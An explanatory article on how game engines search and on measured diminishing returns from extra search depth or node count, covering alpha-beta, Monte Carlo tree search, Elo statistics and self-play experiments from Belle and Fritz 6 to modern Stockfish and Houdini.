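# Diminishing returns to search depth and node count in game engines

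## How do game engines search, and how is the gain from more search measured?

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess, Go or Othello. Nearly all strong engines choose by search. They generate positions that could arise from the current one, score them, and play the move that scores best against good replies. An engine that searches more usually plays better, and *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) traces the first attempts to measure this gain to 1978. Almost everyone expected diminishing returns, meaning that each further step of search adds less strength than the one before, but for a long time the data gave surprisingly weak evidence of them.

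These measurements average over ordinary games, so their implications for an engine's rare, severe mistakes are much less clear. This now matters in practice in Go, where researchers have trained opponents that are good only at beating one particular superhuman program.

A ply is one move by one player, and engines count search depth in plies. A node is one position that an engine examines during a search.

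### Alpha-beta search

Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to either move. An engine that looks two plies ahead stops at the four resulting positions, the leaves of the search tree. It scores each leaf with its evaluation function, a rule or neural network that turns a position into a number without further search. Here +1 means a certain White win and −1 means a certain White loss.

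| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation of the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +0.5 |
| A | A2 | +0.3 |
| B | B1 | −0.4 |
| B | B2 | +0.9 |

White wants the highest number and Black wants the lowest. After A, Black will choose A2, so A is worth +0.3. After B, Black will choose B1, so B is worth −0.4. White therefore plays A. This method of alternately taking the maximum and the minimum is called minimax search, and it requires four evaluations on this tree.

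Alpha-beta search gets the same answer by scoring three positions. It scores A1 and A2 first and finds that White can guarantee +0.3. Then it scores B1 at −0.4. Black can now hold B to −0.4 or less whatever B2 is worth, so White has no reason to play B and the engine skips B2. The search is named after two bounds that it carries down the tree. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. Once a position's value falls outside those bounds, it cannot affect the choice at the root, and the engine stops examining it.

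The saving depends on the order in which the engine searches the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all four leaves. In *Research & Re-Search*, Plaat (1996) works through a 16-leaf tree in which alpha-beta evaluates 11 leaves, but would have evaluated only 7 with perfect ordering.

The engine calls the evaluation function only at the leaves, and the root's value is the score of a single leaf, A2, passed up unchanged. If that score is wrong, the error isn't reduced by averaging it with the scores of other leaves.

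The work needed to search a game tree grows exponentially with depth. With w legal moves in every position and a depth of d plies, full minimax has w^d leaves. Plaat's chess example assumes that w is 35 and that a machine evaluates a million positions per second for three minutes per move. The machine can therefore evaluate 180 million positions, more than 35^5 (about 53 million) but far fewer than 35^6 (about 1.8 billion), so it can search five plies. In the best case, alpha-beta needs only about w^(d/2) leaves. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by the square root of 35, roughly 5.9, and the same machine can search up to twice as deep.

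That multiplier is the effective branching factor, the factor by which the node count grows when the search goes one ply deeper. Modern engines have pushed it far below 5.9 by discarding unpromising lines and searching others to a reduced depth, though they also extend forcing lines such as checks. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, calculate an average branching factor as the node count to the power 1/depth, and for version 15.1 they report values down to 1.5 at high depths. At that rate a 50-ply search takes around 640 million nodes. A plain minimax search would follow every line to the full 50 plies, but in Stockfish most branches end much earlier and some run deeper. Its developers say it overlooks some short checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. A ply in Stockfish therefore represents a rather different amount of work from a ply in a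 1980s chess machine.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS grows the search tree one position at a time instead of searching to a fixed depth. Each pass from the current position down to a new one is called a visit (or a playout or simulation), and the search budget is usually measured in visits. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, prefers visits to seconds because, for a given model and configuration, faster hardware completes a fixed number of visits sooner but doesn't search more.

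A neural network supplies two things for each new position. The policy network gives every legal move a probability before any search. The value network, which is the evaluation function here, estimates the result. At each step down the tree the program picks the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average of the values found so far behind that move. U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention:

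U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the policy probability, N the number of visits to the position, n the number of visits to the move, and c a constant, which Braun sets to 1.5. (Where N is still 0, the formula uses 1.)

In this example, which uses the same tree, the policy network gives A 40% and B 60%. The value network rates the positions directly after those moves at +0.4 for A and +0.6 for B, so B starts with the higher number from both networks. For Black's replies, the policy network gives 60% to the stronger reply to each move, A2 and B1. An untried move counts as Q = 0 to keep the arithmetic simple.

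| Visit | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | New position | Its value | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | B | +0.6 | B: +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.05 | B1 | −0.4 | B: +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.52 | A | +0.4 | A: +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.62 | A2 | +0.3 | A: +0.35 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | A1 | +0.5 | A: +0.40 |

The second visit reaches Black's strong reply B1, so the average for B drops sharply and the next visits go to A. If the search ends here, the engine plays A because it has the most visits.

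Both algorithms chose A without scoring B2. Alpha-beta had shown that B2 could not change the choice at that depth, while MCTS had not yet visited it. They also valued A differently. Alpha-beta's +0.3 is the score of one leaf, whereas MCTS's +0.40 is an average that includes the network's initial estimate and a reply, A1, that a good opponent would avoid. With more visits, MCTS would choose A2 for Black increasingly often, and the average would fall towards +0.3.

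The network's outputs also guide the search, so if the network underrates the right move, the search may rarely examine it. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave two engines a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed chess position with a forced checkmate 30 plies deep. Leela Chess Zero, an open reconstruction of AlphaZero, had not found the mate after 60 million nodes. Its policy network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4% and a losing alternative 15.8%, and 92.5% of the positions it then searched came from the alternative. Stockfish 14 found the mate in about 24 minutes, at a nominal depth of 37. After the researchers played the first move for it, Leela needed only 5.5 million nodes to find the rest, compared with around 500 million for Stockfish. The amount of work per node also varies, so node counts from the two families of engine are hard to compare.

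### The Elo scale

To measure strength, researchers count results. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the average over a match is the score. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate human players, translates scores into rating differences. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the model predicts

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Solving the formula for the rating difference D gives D = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S)), where S is the observed score. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

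| Score of the stronger side | Elo difference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 70% | 147 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 241 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 95% | 511 |
| 99% | 798 |

*Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes CrazyAra, an MCTS engine for a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. With 1,600 simulations per move, CrazyAra beat a copy of itself with 800 by 80 games to 20. Those odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a gain of 400 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 241 Elo points.

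One percentage point of score corresponds to more Elo points the further the score is from 50%, rising from about 7 near 50% to about 19 near 90%. Lopsided matches therefore give less reliable ratings. Draws pull scores towards 50%, which shrinks the Elo differences between strong engines.

Elo ratings are also purely relative, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, identifies a more serious limit, which is that Elo assumes transitivity. If X is stronger than Y and Y is stronger than Z, the system takes X to be stronger than Z by the sum of the two differences. That is false in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings have no predictive value. The assumption holds much better in chess, but the choice of opponent still matters. Braun rated one engine, at 100 visits per move, against Stockfish 13 held to two different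 node limits, using a published rating for each limit. The engine's rating was 2,328 against the weaker setting and 2,456 against the stronger, with 95% intervals that do not overlap.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

If b is the effective branching factor, a search to depth d visits about b^d nodes. Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the node count: d ≈ log(nodes) / log(b). Multiplying the nodes by b adds one ply, whether the engine was searching to 5 plies or 15. Researchers can therefore report the gain from search per node, per doubling of nodes or per ply, and "diminishing returns" means something different in each case.

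Returns per node diminish almost automatically, and no one disputes this kind of diminishing returns. Suppose every doubling of the number of nodes searched adds exactly 100 Elo points. The second million nodes then adds 100 points, the third million adds 58, and the tenth million adds 15.

The gain per doubling is the Elo difference between an engine and the same engine with half the search. If this gain is constant, strength plotted against the logarithm of the node count is a straight line. If returns diminish, the curve flattens as the node count grows. Althoefer (2010), in *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo*, reports that the side with more search may also win by less at very small budgets, so a curve can steepen before it flattens.

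The gain per ply compares depth d + 1 with depth d. With a constant branching factor b, it is a fixed multiple of the gain per doubling, since one ply takes log₂(b) doublings. An engine that gains 250 Elo points per ply with an effective branching factor of 5.5 needs log₂(5.5) = 2.46 doublings per ply, so it gains about 102 points per doubling. With a branching factor of 1.5, a ply takes only 0.58 of a doubling, and the same 102 points per doubling would equal only 60 points per ply. An engine whose branching factor falls as it searches deeper, as Stockfish's does, can therefore show shrinking gains per ply while its gain per doubling stays constant. Without the branching factor, the gain per ply is a poor measure of the value of computing power, and the gain per doubling is safer for comparing engines from different decades.

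### The self-play handicap match

The standard way to measure these gains is to have an engine play a copy of itself that has a smaller search budget. Ken Thompson pioneered the method in the early 1980s with his chess machine Belle. The weaker copy can search one ply less deeply, or get half the thinking time, processors or visits. Everything else has to be identical so that the score reflects only the difference in search.

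Heinz, who ran matches between copies of the commercial chess program Fritz 6 searching to different depths, warns against giving the deeper copy a larger hash table (the memory in which an engine stores positions it has already searched). He had the two sides play each opening twice with colours reversed. To check that the opening book was fair, he also ran 2,500 games between two identical copies, in which White scored 51.4%. He points out that "fixed depth" is ambiguous. In theory it means that every line has the same length, but in practice it nearly always means that the engine stops after a given iteration, with all its pruning and extensions still switched on.

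The matches also have to be long. The standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n). A 75% score over 20 games, the length of Thompson's matches, has a 95% interval of 56% to 94%, or about 40 to nearly 480 Elo points. Over 1,000 games, the same score has an interval of 167 to 217 points. According to Heinz, detecting diminishing returns with 95% confidence takes at least roughly 1,000 games per match, and none of the earlier chess experiments he reviewed met his standard. CrazyAra's 241 points, measured over 100 games, have an error of 89 points.

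Longer matches do not fix two other weaknesses. The first is that self-play may exaggerate the value of search. Two copies of an engine agree about most positions, so their games tend to be decided by the few where the extra search changes the move, and in those the deeper copy usually has better information. An unrelated opponent has different strengths and makes different errors, which should reduce the advantage. This argument is plausible but not well established, and in 2000 Heinz still listed the size of self-play rating differences among the unresolved questions.

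The other weakness is that both sides share one evaluation function. If it misjudges some kind of position, both sides make the same error, neither steers toward such positions, and the match score barely reflects the flaw. In *Issue with self play testing*, the engine programmer CRoberson describes this problem after adding knowledge of a certain attack on the king to the chess engine Ares. The new version beat the old by 28 Elo points, but CRoberson suspected that the real gain might be twice that, because the old version never launched such attacks and so the match never tested the new version's defence against them. CRoberson had changed the evaluation rather than the search budget, but a handicap match has the same weakness, and this bias makes the measured gain too small.

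Researchers can avoid some of this by rating every search budget against a fixed set of other players, as Braun did with Stockfish. *AlphaViT* (2024) does the same for Connect 4 on a large board, using MCTS with 10 to 6,400 simulations per move. Ratings rose steeply up to 1,600 simulations, did not improve at 3,200, and gained only about 30 points at 6,400. However, a fixed set of opponents can reveal only the flaws that those opponents exploit.

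Whichever opponents are used, a match of this kind measures average-case strength, which is the result an engine can expect over the opponents and positions that normally occur. Worst-case error is the most damaging mistake that any opponent could lead the engine into, even if the position rarely comes up in ordinary play. Game theorists use a separate measure, exploitability, for how much the best possible opponent could gain from such mistakes.

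## What did the first depth-against-depth chess matches show?

James Gillogly and Monty Newborn made the earliest attempts to measure the value of search in 1978. Working independently, they compared the strength of chess programs with the computing power behind them, rather than playing copies of one engine against each other.

Gillogly designed his program, Technology, to be simple and transparent so that it could serve as a benchmark for progress in hardware. *The technology chess program* describes a brute-force search that scored final positions by material alone and used a little positional analysis at the root to break ties. Gillogly's "technology curve" plotted playing strength against machine power, which the Chessprogramming wiki defines as the binary logarithm of nodes per second. Each unit of machine power is therefore one doubling of speed, and the slope of the curve is the gain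 in strength per doubling.

For different programs, Newborn compared the number of nodes searched in three minutes (the average time for a tournament move) with the rating implied by tournament results. He suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds about 100 rating points. With an effective branching factor of 5.5, that is roughly 250 points per ply.

A program that searches more nodes than another may also have a better evaluation function or opening book, so comparing their tournament ratings can't isolate the effect of speed. David Levy and Newborn later plotted the ratings of the best programs against the year they achieved them, so their results also reflect every other kind of progress. According to Heinz, all these comparisons led to speculative extrapolation, and by 1997 Levy was writing about the "meta-science of prediction in computer chess".

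### Belle against Belle

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977. By Newborn's later account, Thompson ran two self-play experiments with it in the late 1970s. He published one in 1982 and the other, with Condon, in 1983. Because the copies of Belle differed only in search depth, the experiments avoided the problem with Newborn's comparison.

In the 1982 experiment, versions of Belle played five 20-game matches, each against a version that searched one ply less, from 4 plies against 3 up to 8 against 7. Belle at 4 plies scored 16 out of 20 against Belle at 3, and Belle at 5 plies scored 14.5 against Belle at 4. The average gain over the five matches was 246 Elo points per ply, almost exactly what Newborn's rule predicts, and there was no sign of diminishing returns at any depth.

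The 1983 experiment went one ply deeper. Six versions, searching from 4 to 9 plies, each played 20 games against every other version, for a total of 300 games. The average rating gain was 217 points per ply. Condon and Thompson wrote that Newborn's relation held from 4 to 6 plies, but that over the wider range "ratings do not grow as fast as predicted". They left any major conclusions to the reader.

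Heinz agrees that the ratings hint at slightly diminishing returns from 6 plies onwards, but he considers the results statistically insignificant. This is compatible with Condon and Thompson's statement, because they described the ratings they observed, while Heinz asked whether the same pattern would probably reappear if someone repeated the experiment.

In a 1997 book about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, Newborn noted that strength in his own data rose almost linearly with depth up to a rating of about 2,500, while in Thompson's data the gains shrank above 2,000. The curve had to flatten eventually, because no engine can do better than perfect play, but neither set of data showed how soon.

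Thompson discussed this work in the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005). He remembered a gain of a hundred points for every doubling of computing power. He said the curve approached a limit, but Belle was still on the steep part, so nobody could tell where it would bend. At the time, he had used what he called "really fake-y" calculations to estimate that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class.

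That estimate implies a gain per ply less than half of what Belle showed in self-play. Thompson recalled that Belle searched 8 full plies and played at about 2,300, while the best human players of the early 1980s were rated around 2,700. Four or five more plies would then have to add only 400 points, or 80 to 100 per ply. Either Thompson expected the gains to shrink, or he did not expect a gain against a copy of Belle to carry over in full to human opponents.

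### The error bar on a 20-game match

Belle's score at 5 plies against 4 was 14.5 out of 20, or 72.5%, which corresponds to +168 Elo. The standard error of that score is

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 20) ≈ 0.100.

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 52.9% to 92.1%, or +20 to +426 Elo. The match is just enough to show that the extra ply helped, but the true gain could be almost zero or well over twice the one observed. The estimate from the match between 4 and 3 plies is even less reliable, because Heinz's formula requires each side to have scored more than 4 points and Belle at 3 plies scored exactly 4. When a side scores 4 or fewer, the formula understates the uncertainty.

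Pooling the matches gives a more precise estimate of the average gain per ply. If all five matches of 1982 had scores near 80%, the average gain of 246 Elo points has a 95% range of about 160 to 330, so Belle gained a lot from each additional ply. But pooling doesn't help detect diminishing returns, which are a difference between matches. The difference between two 20-game results has a larger error than either result alone. With scores near 75%, its standard error is about 130 points, so the matches could not reliably show a 50-point drop in the gain per ply from one match to the next.

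Arsenault (1999) underestimated how many games such matches need. In a Usenet post, *Suggested chess experiment*, he proposed matching the commercial program Fritz against itself, with one side searching one ply deeper. He didn't know that Thompson had already done this with Belle, and he guessed that 16 games per match would give 95% confidence. Heinz replied, quoting one of his own articles, that each match would need about 500 games to assess rating differences of 70 points and about 1,000 for differences of 40 to 50.

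A 500-game match with a score of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±35 Elo points, so the intervals of two such matches overlap unless their results differ by about 70 points.

### Six more programs

Between 1988 and 1997, researchers repeated Thompson's experiment with other programs. Some varied search depth, and others varied thinking time or the number of processors.

| Program | Published | What differed | Games in all | Games per match | Average gain (Elo) |
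|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | depth, 3–8 plies | 100 | 20 | 246 per ply |
| Belle | 1983 | depth, 4–9 plies | 300 | 20 | 217 per ply |
| TechMate | 1988 | thinking time | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling |
| Hitech | 1990 | depth, 4–9 plies | 1,056 (with Lotech) | 16 | 195 per ply |
| Lotech | 1990 | depth, 4–9 plies | 1,056 (with Hitech) | 16 | 232 per ply |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | number of processors | 450 | 50 | 109 per doubling |
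| Phoenix | 1996 | depth, 3–9 plies | 120 | 20 | 228 per ply |
| The Turk | 1997 | depth, 3–9 plies | 480 | 80 | about 200 per ply |

Szabo and Szabo (1988) drew the boldest conclusion. They connected two Atari ST home computers, had copies of their program TechMate play each other at different time settings, and combined the results with those from Belle. They concluded that the advantage of improved technology "rapidly decreases" as machines become more powerful. Heinz sees only slight diminishing returns in their data. The total of 6,882 games is large, but the Szabos spread them very unevenly, and the copies with the longest thinking times played too few games for a reliable result. Games between deep-searching copies take the longest to play, so it is easy to end up with the least data at the greatest depths, where diminishing returns should appear.

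Hitech was a chess machine built by Hans Berliner's team, and Lotech was the same machine with less chess knowledge. Lotech's evaluation function considered material, piece centralisation and pawn structure, but left out specifics such as king safety. Berliner and his colleagues made six versions of each machine, with search depths from 4 to 9 plies, and had all twelve play one another. Robert Hyatt, who programmed the chess engine Crafty, typed out the full table of results in the discussion Arsenault had started.

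In that table, the Hitech versions searching 5 to 9 plies scored 13.5, 12, 12, 13 and 13 points out of 16 against the version one ply below. The Lotech versions scored 13, 13, 14, 14 and 14. Neither series falls steadily, and Lotech's rises a little. Heinz nevertheless found possible signs of limited diminishing returns from 6 plies onwards in the ratings, which also reflect games between versions more than one ply apart, but he found no clear trend at the greater depths.

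The average gain also depends on which matches are counted. Matches between neighbouring versions alone imply about 237 Elo points per ply for Hitech and 305 for Lotech, well above the 195 and 232 that Heinz reports for the whole tournament. The format may also account for part of the drop from 246 to 217 for Belle, because the first figure comes from matches between neighbours and the second from a tournament in which all versions met.

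In Hyatt's table, Lotech searching 9 plies scored 8.5 out of 16 against Hitech searching 7, so two extra plies roughly made up for Lotech's simpler evaluation function.

Peter Mysliwietz ran his experiment with Zugzwang, a program that could divide its search among many processors. Each copy ran roughly twice as fast as the next, and nine doublings covered a speed range of about 500 to 1. The ratings showed no diminishing returns. Heinz put the 95% range for the average gain at 76 to 143 points per doubling. A single 50-game match is much less informative, since a typical result of +109 has a range of about +14 to +224. As Heinz says, the data neither support nor refute the idea that gains shrink. Mysliwietz had criticised the statistical uncertainty of self-play experiments in 1994, well before Heinz did.

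Jonathan Schaeffer's Phoenix showed one hint of diminishing returns, in the match between copies searching 9 and 8 plies. This was the last of six matches, each of only 20 games. In matches with The Turk, by Yngvi Björnsson and Andreas Junghanns, the deeper copy's score instead rose steadily from 6 plies onwards. Eighty games are enough to show which copy is stronger, but a measured gain of 200 rating points still has a 95% range of roughly 120 to 310.

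In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) summarized the chess results as a score of roughly 80% for a program against a copy that searches one ply less. They believed that diminishing returns existed in chess but that the programs' frequent errors and the length of self-play games hid them. Heinz found their evidence statistically unconvincing. By the end of the 1990s, every experiment had found a large gain from more search without establishing whether that gain shrank as depth increased.

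### Fritz 6

Heinz set out to play enough games to answer this. He chose Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, partly because anyone could buy it and repeat the experiment. Earlier researchers had used their own unpublished programs and, in several cases, special hardware. At his request, ChessBase, the company that sold Fritz, added an option to play handicap matches.

The matches ran for several months from December 1999 on ordinary PCs with processors of 300 to 500 MHz. Both copies had 32 MB of hash table and picked their openings at random from the same large book. Because other features might interfere with a comparison of depth, Heinz switched off learning from earlier games, endgame databases, thinking during the opponent's turn and early resignation. He also set "contempt", a parameter that makes an engine avoid or accept draws, to zero.

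Fritz used iterative deepening, in which an engine completes a search with a nominal depth of 1 ply, then one of 2 plies, and so on. Heinz limited the number of these iterations but left Fritz's pruning and extensions switched on. A ply of Fritz is therefore not equivalent to one of Belle's "full plies", and the two programs' gains are not directly comparable.

Heinz's memo of May 2000 reports 17,150 games, including the calibration match between identical copies. The three deepest of the seven handicap matches had only 1,050 games each at that point. The version he published in 2001 has 24,000 games, 3,000 in every match. The table below shows the final results, as printed in Haworth's *Self-play* (2002), beside the Elo gains from the memo.

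| Plies | Deeper copy wins | Draws | Deeper copy loses | Score | Elo gain, final | Elo gain, 2000 memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | +159 | +159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | +169 | +169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | +137 | +137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | +134 | +118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | +115 | +112 |
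| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | +92 | +101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | +84 | +84 |

The gain from searching one more ply halves, from 169 Elo points at 7 plies to 84 at 12. At 12 plies, the copy that searches one ply deeper still wins about three times as many games as it loses.

Heinz's test for diminishing returns compares the deeper copy's lead (its score minus its opponent's) across the matches. If an extra ply were always worth the same, one value of this lead should fit inside the 95% ranges of all seven matches. No value does in the memo, because the ranges for 6 against 5 and 7 against 6 lie at or above 39.7 percentage points, while those for the four matches from 9 against 8 upwards lie at or below 36.9.

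This rules out constant returns over the whole range, but it doesn't establish how the returns decline. From the memo's data, Heinz could not rule out that the gain was constant up to 8 plies and then constant at a lower level from 8 to 12. He thought this very unlikely because the scores fell so steadily.

Haworth showed that the evidence was stronger than Heinz had claimed, partly because Heinz's test was too strict. Heinz had required that the error ranges of different matches not overlap. Because the matches are independent, the difference between two scores only needs to be large compared with its own standard error.

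The other reason is that Heinz's formula treats two draws as a win and a loss. A draw is always worth exactly half a point, so a match with many draws varies less than one in which every game is decisive. If s is the average score and d the proportion of draws, the variance per game is

s(1 − s) − d/4

instead of s(1 − s). At 12 plies against 11, where more than half of the games were draws, this correction makes the error bar about a third narrower. The gain of 84 Elo points then has a 95% range of roughly 75 to 92, and the gain of 169 at 7 against 6 a range of 158 to 179. Belle's match at 5 plies against 4 had also ended with a score of 72.5%, but with a range of more than 400 points.

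With these corrections, Haworth was at least 99.9% confident that the score declines over any two steps of depth. The evidence for single steps is weaker. The score barely changes between 8 against 7 and 9 against 8, and Haworth was only 68% confident that it falls there. It appears to rise slightly from 6 against 5 to 7 against 6, although this may be chance.

The result at 9 against 8 needs some caution. The memo already had 2,500 games of this match, in which the deeper copy scored 66.4%. If Heinz reached the final figures by adding 500 more games, the deeper copy must have scored 78.2% in those, with less than half the previous proportion of draws. Chance can't plausibly explain such a jump, so he may have replaced some of the earlier games, or something about the setup may have changed. The other matches he extended show no comparable jump. The decline is smoother with the memo's figure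 of 118 points, but with either figure the gain at 12 plies is much smaller than at 7.

This decline would also have been hard to detect in matches as short as Thompson's. Suppose Fritz had played 20 games at 7 plies against 6 and another 20 at 12 against 11, with true scores and draw rates equal to those in the table. The deeper pair would have shown the larger gain about 15% of the time. The decline would have reached 95% significance in fewer than one experiment in five, even though the true gain had halved. The absence of a clear trend in Belle, Hitech or Phoenix is therefore very weak evidence that their returns were constant.

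Most of the decline in Fritz's scores came from draws. The deeper copy lost about as often at 12 plies as at 7, but it won less often and drew more. It won 81% of the decisive games both at 6 plies against 5 and at 10 against 9, although its Elo gain fell from 159 to 115 between those two matches. Its share of decisive games dropped only in the last two matches, to 76% and then 75%. So up to about 10 plies, the benefit of an extra ply shrank mainly because fewer games had a winner.

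Haworth could not explain why the loss rate showed no trend. He also asked whether one should compare each match with the one two plies shallower, since an evaluation function may favour the side to move, which alternates with each ply of depth. In a follow-up, Heinz (2003) discussed such questions of method, including the comparability of search depths, duplicate games, the possible influence of hash tables and the statistics of self-play matches.

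More games with Fritz 6 would not show whether other engines behave the same way. Heinz called for experiments with other programs to make sure that he was not "only measuring weird artifacts of Fritz 6".

These matches also do not show whether the gain per doubling of computing power fell, because Heinz measured the gain per ply and Fritz's effective branching factor may have changed with depth. For the gain per doubling to stay constant, that factor would have had to fall from, say, 4 at 7 plies to 2 at 12. A fall that large within five plies seems unlikely, but a smaller one would mean that the returns on computing power diminished more slowly than the gain per ply, which dropped from 169 to 84.

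## What does doubling the search buy a modern chess engine?

Heinz measured Fritz's gain per ply, which is hard to translate into computing power. Later testers avoided the problem by limiting nodes or seconds instead of plies. Kai Laskos, a member of the computer-chess forum TalkChess, did this by matching two copies of Houdini 3, a commercial alpha-beta engine, with one searching twice as many nodes per move as the other. *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* reports the results of twelve matches of about 1,000 to 5,000 games each, which are shown in the table. The last column, calculated from those results, is the number of games the copy with more nodes won for each game it lost.

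| Nodes per move | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 | 11.0 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 74% | 18% | 7% | 280 | 9.9 |
| 16,000 against 8,000 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 237 | 7.8 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 63% | 27% | 9% | 208 | 6.6 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 179 | 5.8 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 52% | 38% | 10% | 156 | 5.2 |
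| 256,000 against 128,000 | 47% | 43% | 10% | 136 | 4.7 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 45% | 47% | 8% | 134 | 5.4 |
| 1 million against 512,000 | 40% | 51% | 8% | 115 | 4.8 |
| 2 million against 1 million | 34% | 57% | 8% | 93 | 4.1 |
| 4 million against 2 million | 31% | 61% | 9% | 79 | 3.6 |
| 8 million against 4 million | 29% | 64% | 7% | 78 | 4.1 |

The gain per doubling fell by about three quarters, from 303 Elo points to 78. The last match has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance can't explain the decline. A changing branching factor can't explain it either, because Laskos counted the nodes directly.

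Other engines also gain less from each doubling. In *Doubling of time control*, the tester fastgm doubled the thinking time of Komodo 9.3, another commercial engine, eight times and played 3,000 games per match. The successive gains were 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points.

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8 to estimate how it would have played on older computers. Stockfish lost only 14 points from the first halving, from 90 to 45 seconds, but far more from each halving at very low speeds. The 14-point estimate comes from 100 games. Even if 80 of them were draws, the 95% range would be about 30 points either way, so the true loss could be zero or more than 40. The overall shape of the curve is more reliable than its top end. Stockfish's gains fell below 70 points per doubling at around 1 million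 nodes per move, whereas Houdini still gained 78 at 4 million, so where the curve flattens depends on the engine.

A flat curve at the top also means an engine can lose a great deal of computing power without becoming weak. Hippke had earlier estimated that Stockfish 8, rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions, would still play at about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 home PC.

In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Meloni tied the curve for Stockfish 13 to human ratings. He played more than 110,000 games with the engine limited to between 1 node and 256 million nodes per move. He anchored the ratings to Fruit 2.2.1, an older engine rated 2,830 on a Swedish list whose scale comes from hundreds of games between computers and people. Stockfish needed fewer than 1,000 nodes per move to beat a good club player and fewer than 100,000, which a modern PC searches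 in a fraction of a second, to beat Fruit. The curve was nearly flat at the top, although Meloni played only a few hundred games at 256 million nodes.

Meloni also compared Stockfish 13's neural evaluation function with its older handwritten one. At high node counts, the neural version played as well as the handwritten version did with 16 times as many nodes. With both at 64 million nodes, its lead was about 100 Elo points. The neural version therefore gained about 100 points between 4 and 64 million nodes, or only 25 per doubling. A better evaluation function was worth as much as four doublings of search. (It also takes about twice as long per node, so at equal thinking time the lead was 50 to 60 points.)

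### Do newer versions gain less?

Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the developers' test results, includes self-play matches in which one copy gets 20% more time. Version 17.1 gained 29 ± 4 points from the extra time. A 20% increase is about a quarter of a doubling, so this corresponds to about 110 points per doubling. Every release from version 5 onwards gained between 28 and 39 points, with no clear trend, even though the newer versions are hundreds of points stronger. The developers do not state the time limit for these games, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other measurements.

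In a tournament between versions 7 and 15, by contrast, version 15 gained less from extra time than version 7. Each version entered twice, once with 20% more time, and each side had only 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move. On the developers' unbalanced openings, the extra time was worth 38 points to version 7 and 25 to version 15. The gain was also smaller for version 15 on two other sets of openings. Newer versions may therefore gain somewhat less from extra time, but the evidence is mixed.

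Game length has a clearer effect. In tests from around 2020, making Stockfish 1% faster added 2.1 points in 10-second games and 1.4 points in 60-second games. More processors help less than more time, because parallel searches repeat some of each other's work. In 60-second games, eight threads gained 179 points over one thread, while eight times the thinking time gained 218.

The developers also played Stockfish at each depth from 2 to 18 plies against itself at one ply less. The gain was 191 points at 8 plies and fell to 52 at 18. At depths 2 to 7, the gains were 170, 92, 146, 109, 153 and 131 points. They were larger when the deeper copy searched an even number of plies, which supports Haworth's suspicion that odd and even depths are not directly comparable.

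Converting these figures into gains per doubling requires node counts, and the developers' counts come from a single search of the starting position for each version. With version 17.1's counts, the gain per doubling falls from about 190 points between 8 and 13 plies to about 114 between 13 and 18. With version 18's counts, it rises from 163 to 175. A single search is too noisy for this conversion.

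### Where would the curve end?

Several forum members tried to calculate how far the engines still were from the ceiling of perfect play. Laskos fitted a curve to the Houdini results and added up all the doublings still to come. The total was 1,707 points above Houdini's rating on a list whose games allow 40 minutes for 40 moves. He also gave a simpler rule of thumb, in which N is the number of nodes per move:

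gain per doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

The forum member Ajedrecista added up the gains from this formula and got a ceiling only about 1,370 to 1,420 points away. On a later page of the *Doubling of time control* discussion, Ajedrecista fitted a different curve to the Komodo results. It missed the measured ratings by an average of 7 points, but implied that fewer than 100 points remained to be gained beyond the last measurement, which used roughly the same time limit as the rating list. The engines differ, which could account for some of the gap. But curves that agree well over the measured range can still imply very different limits, so none of these estimates is very reliable.

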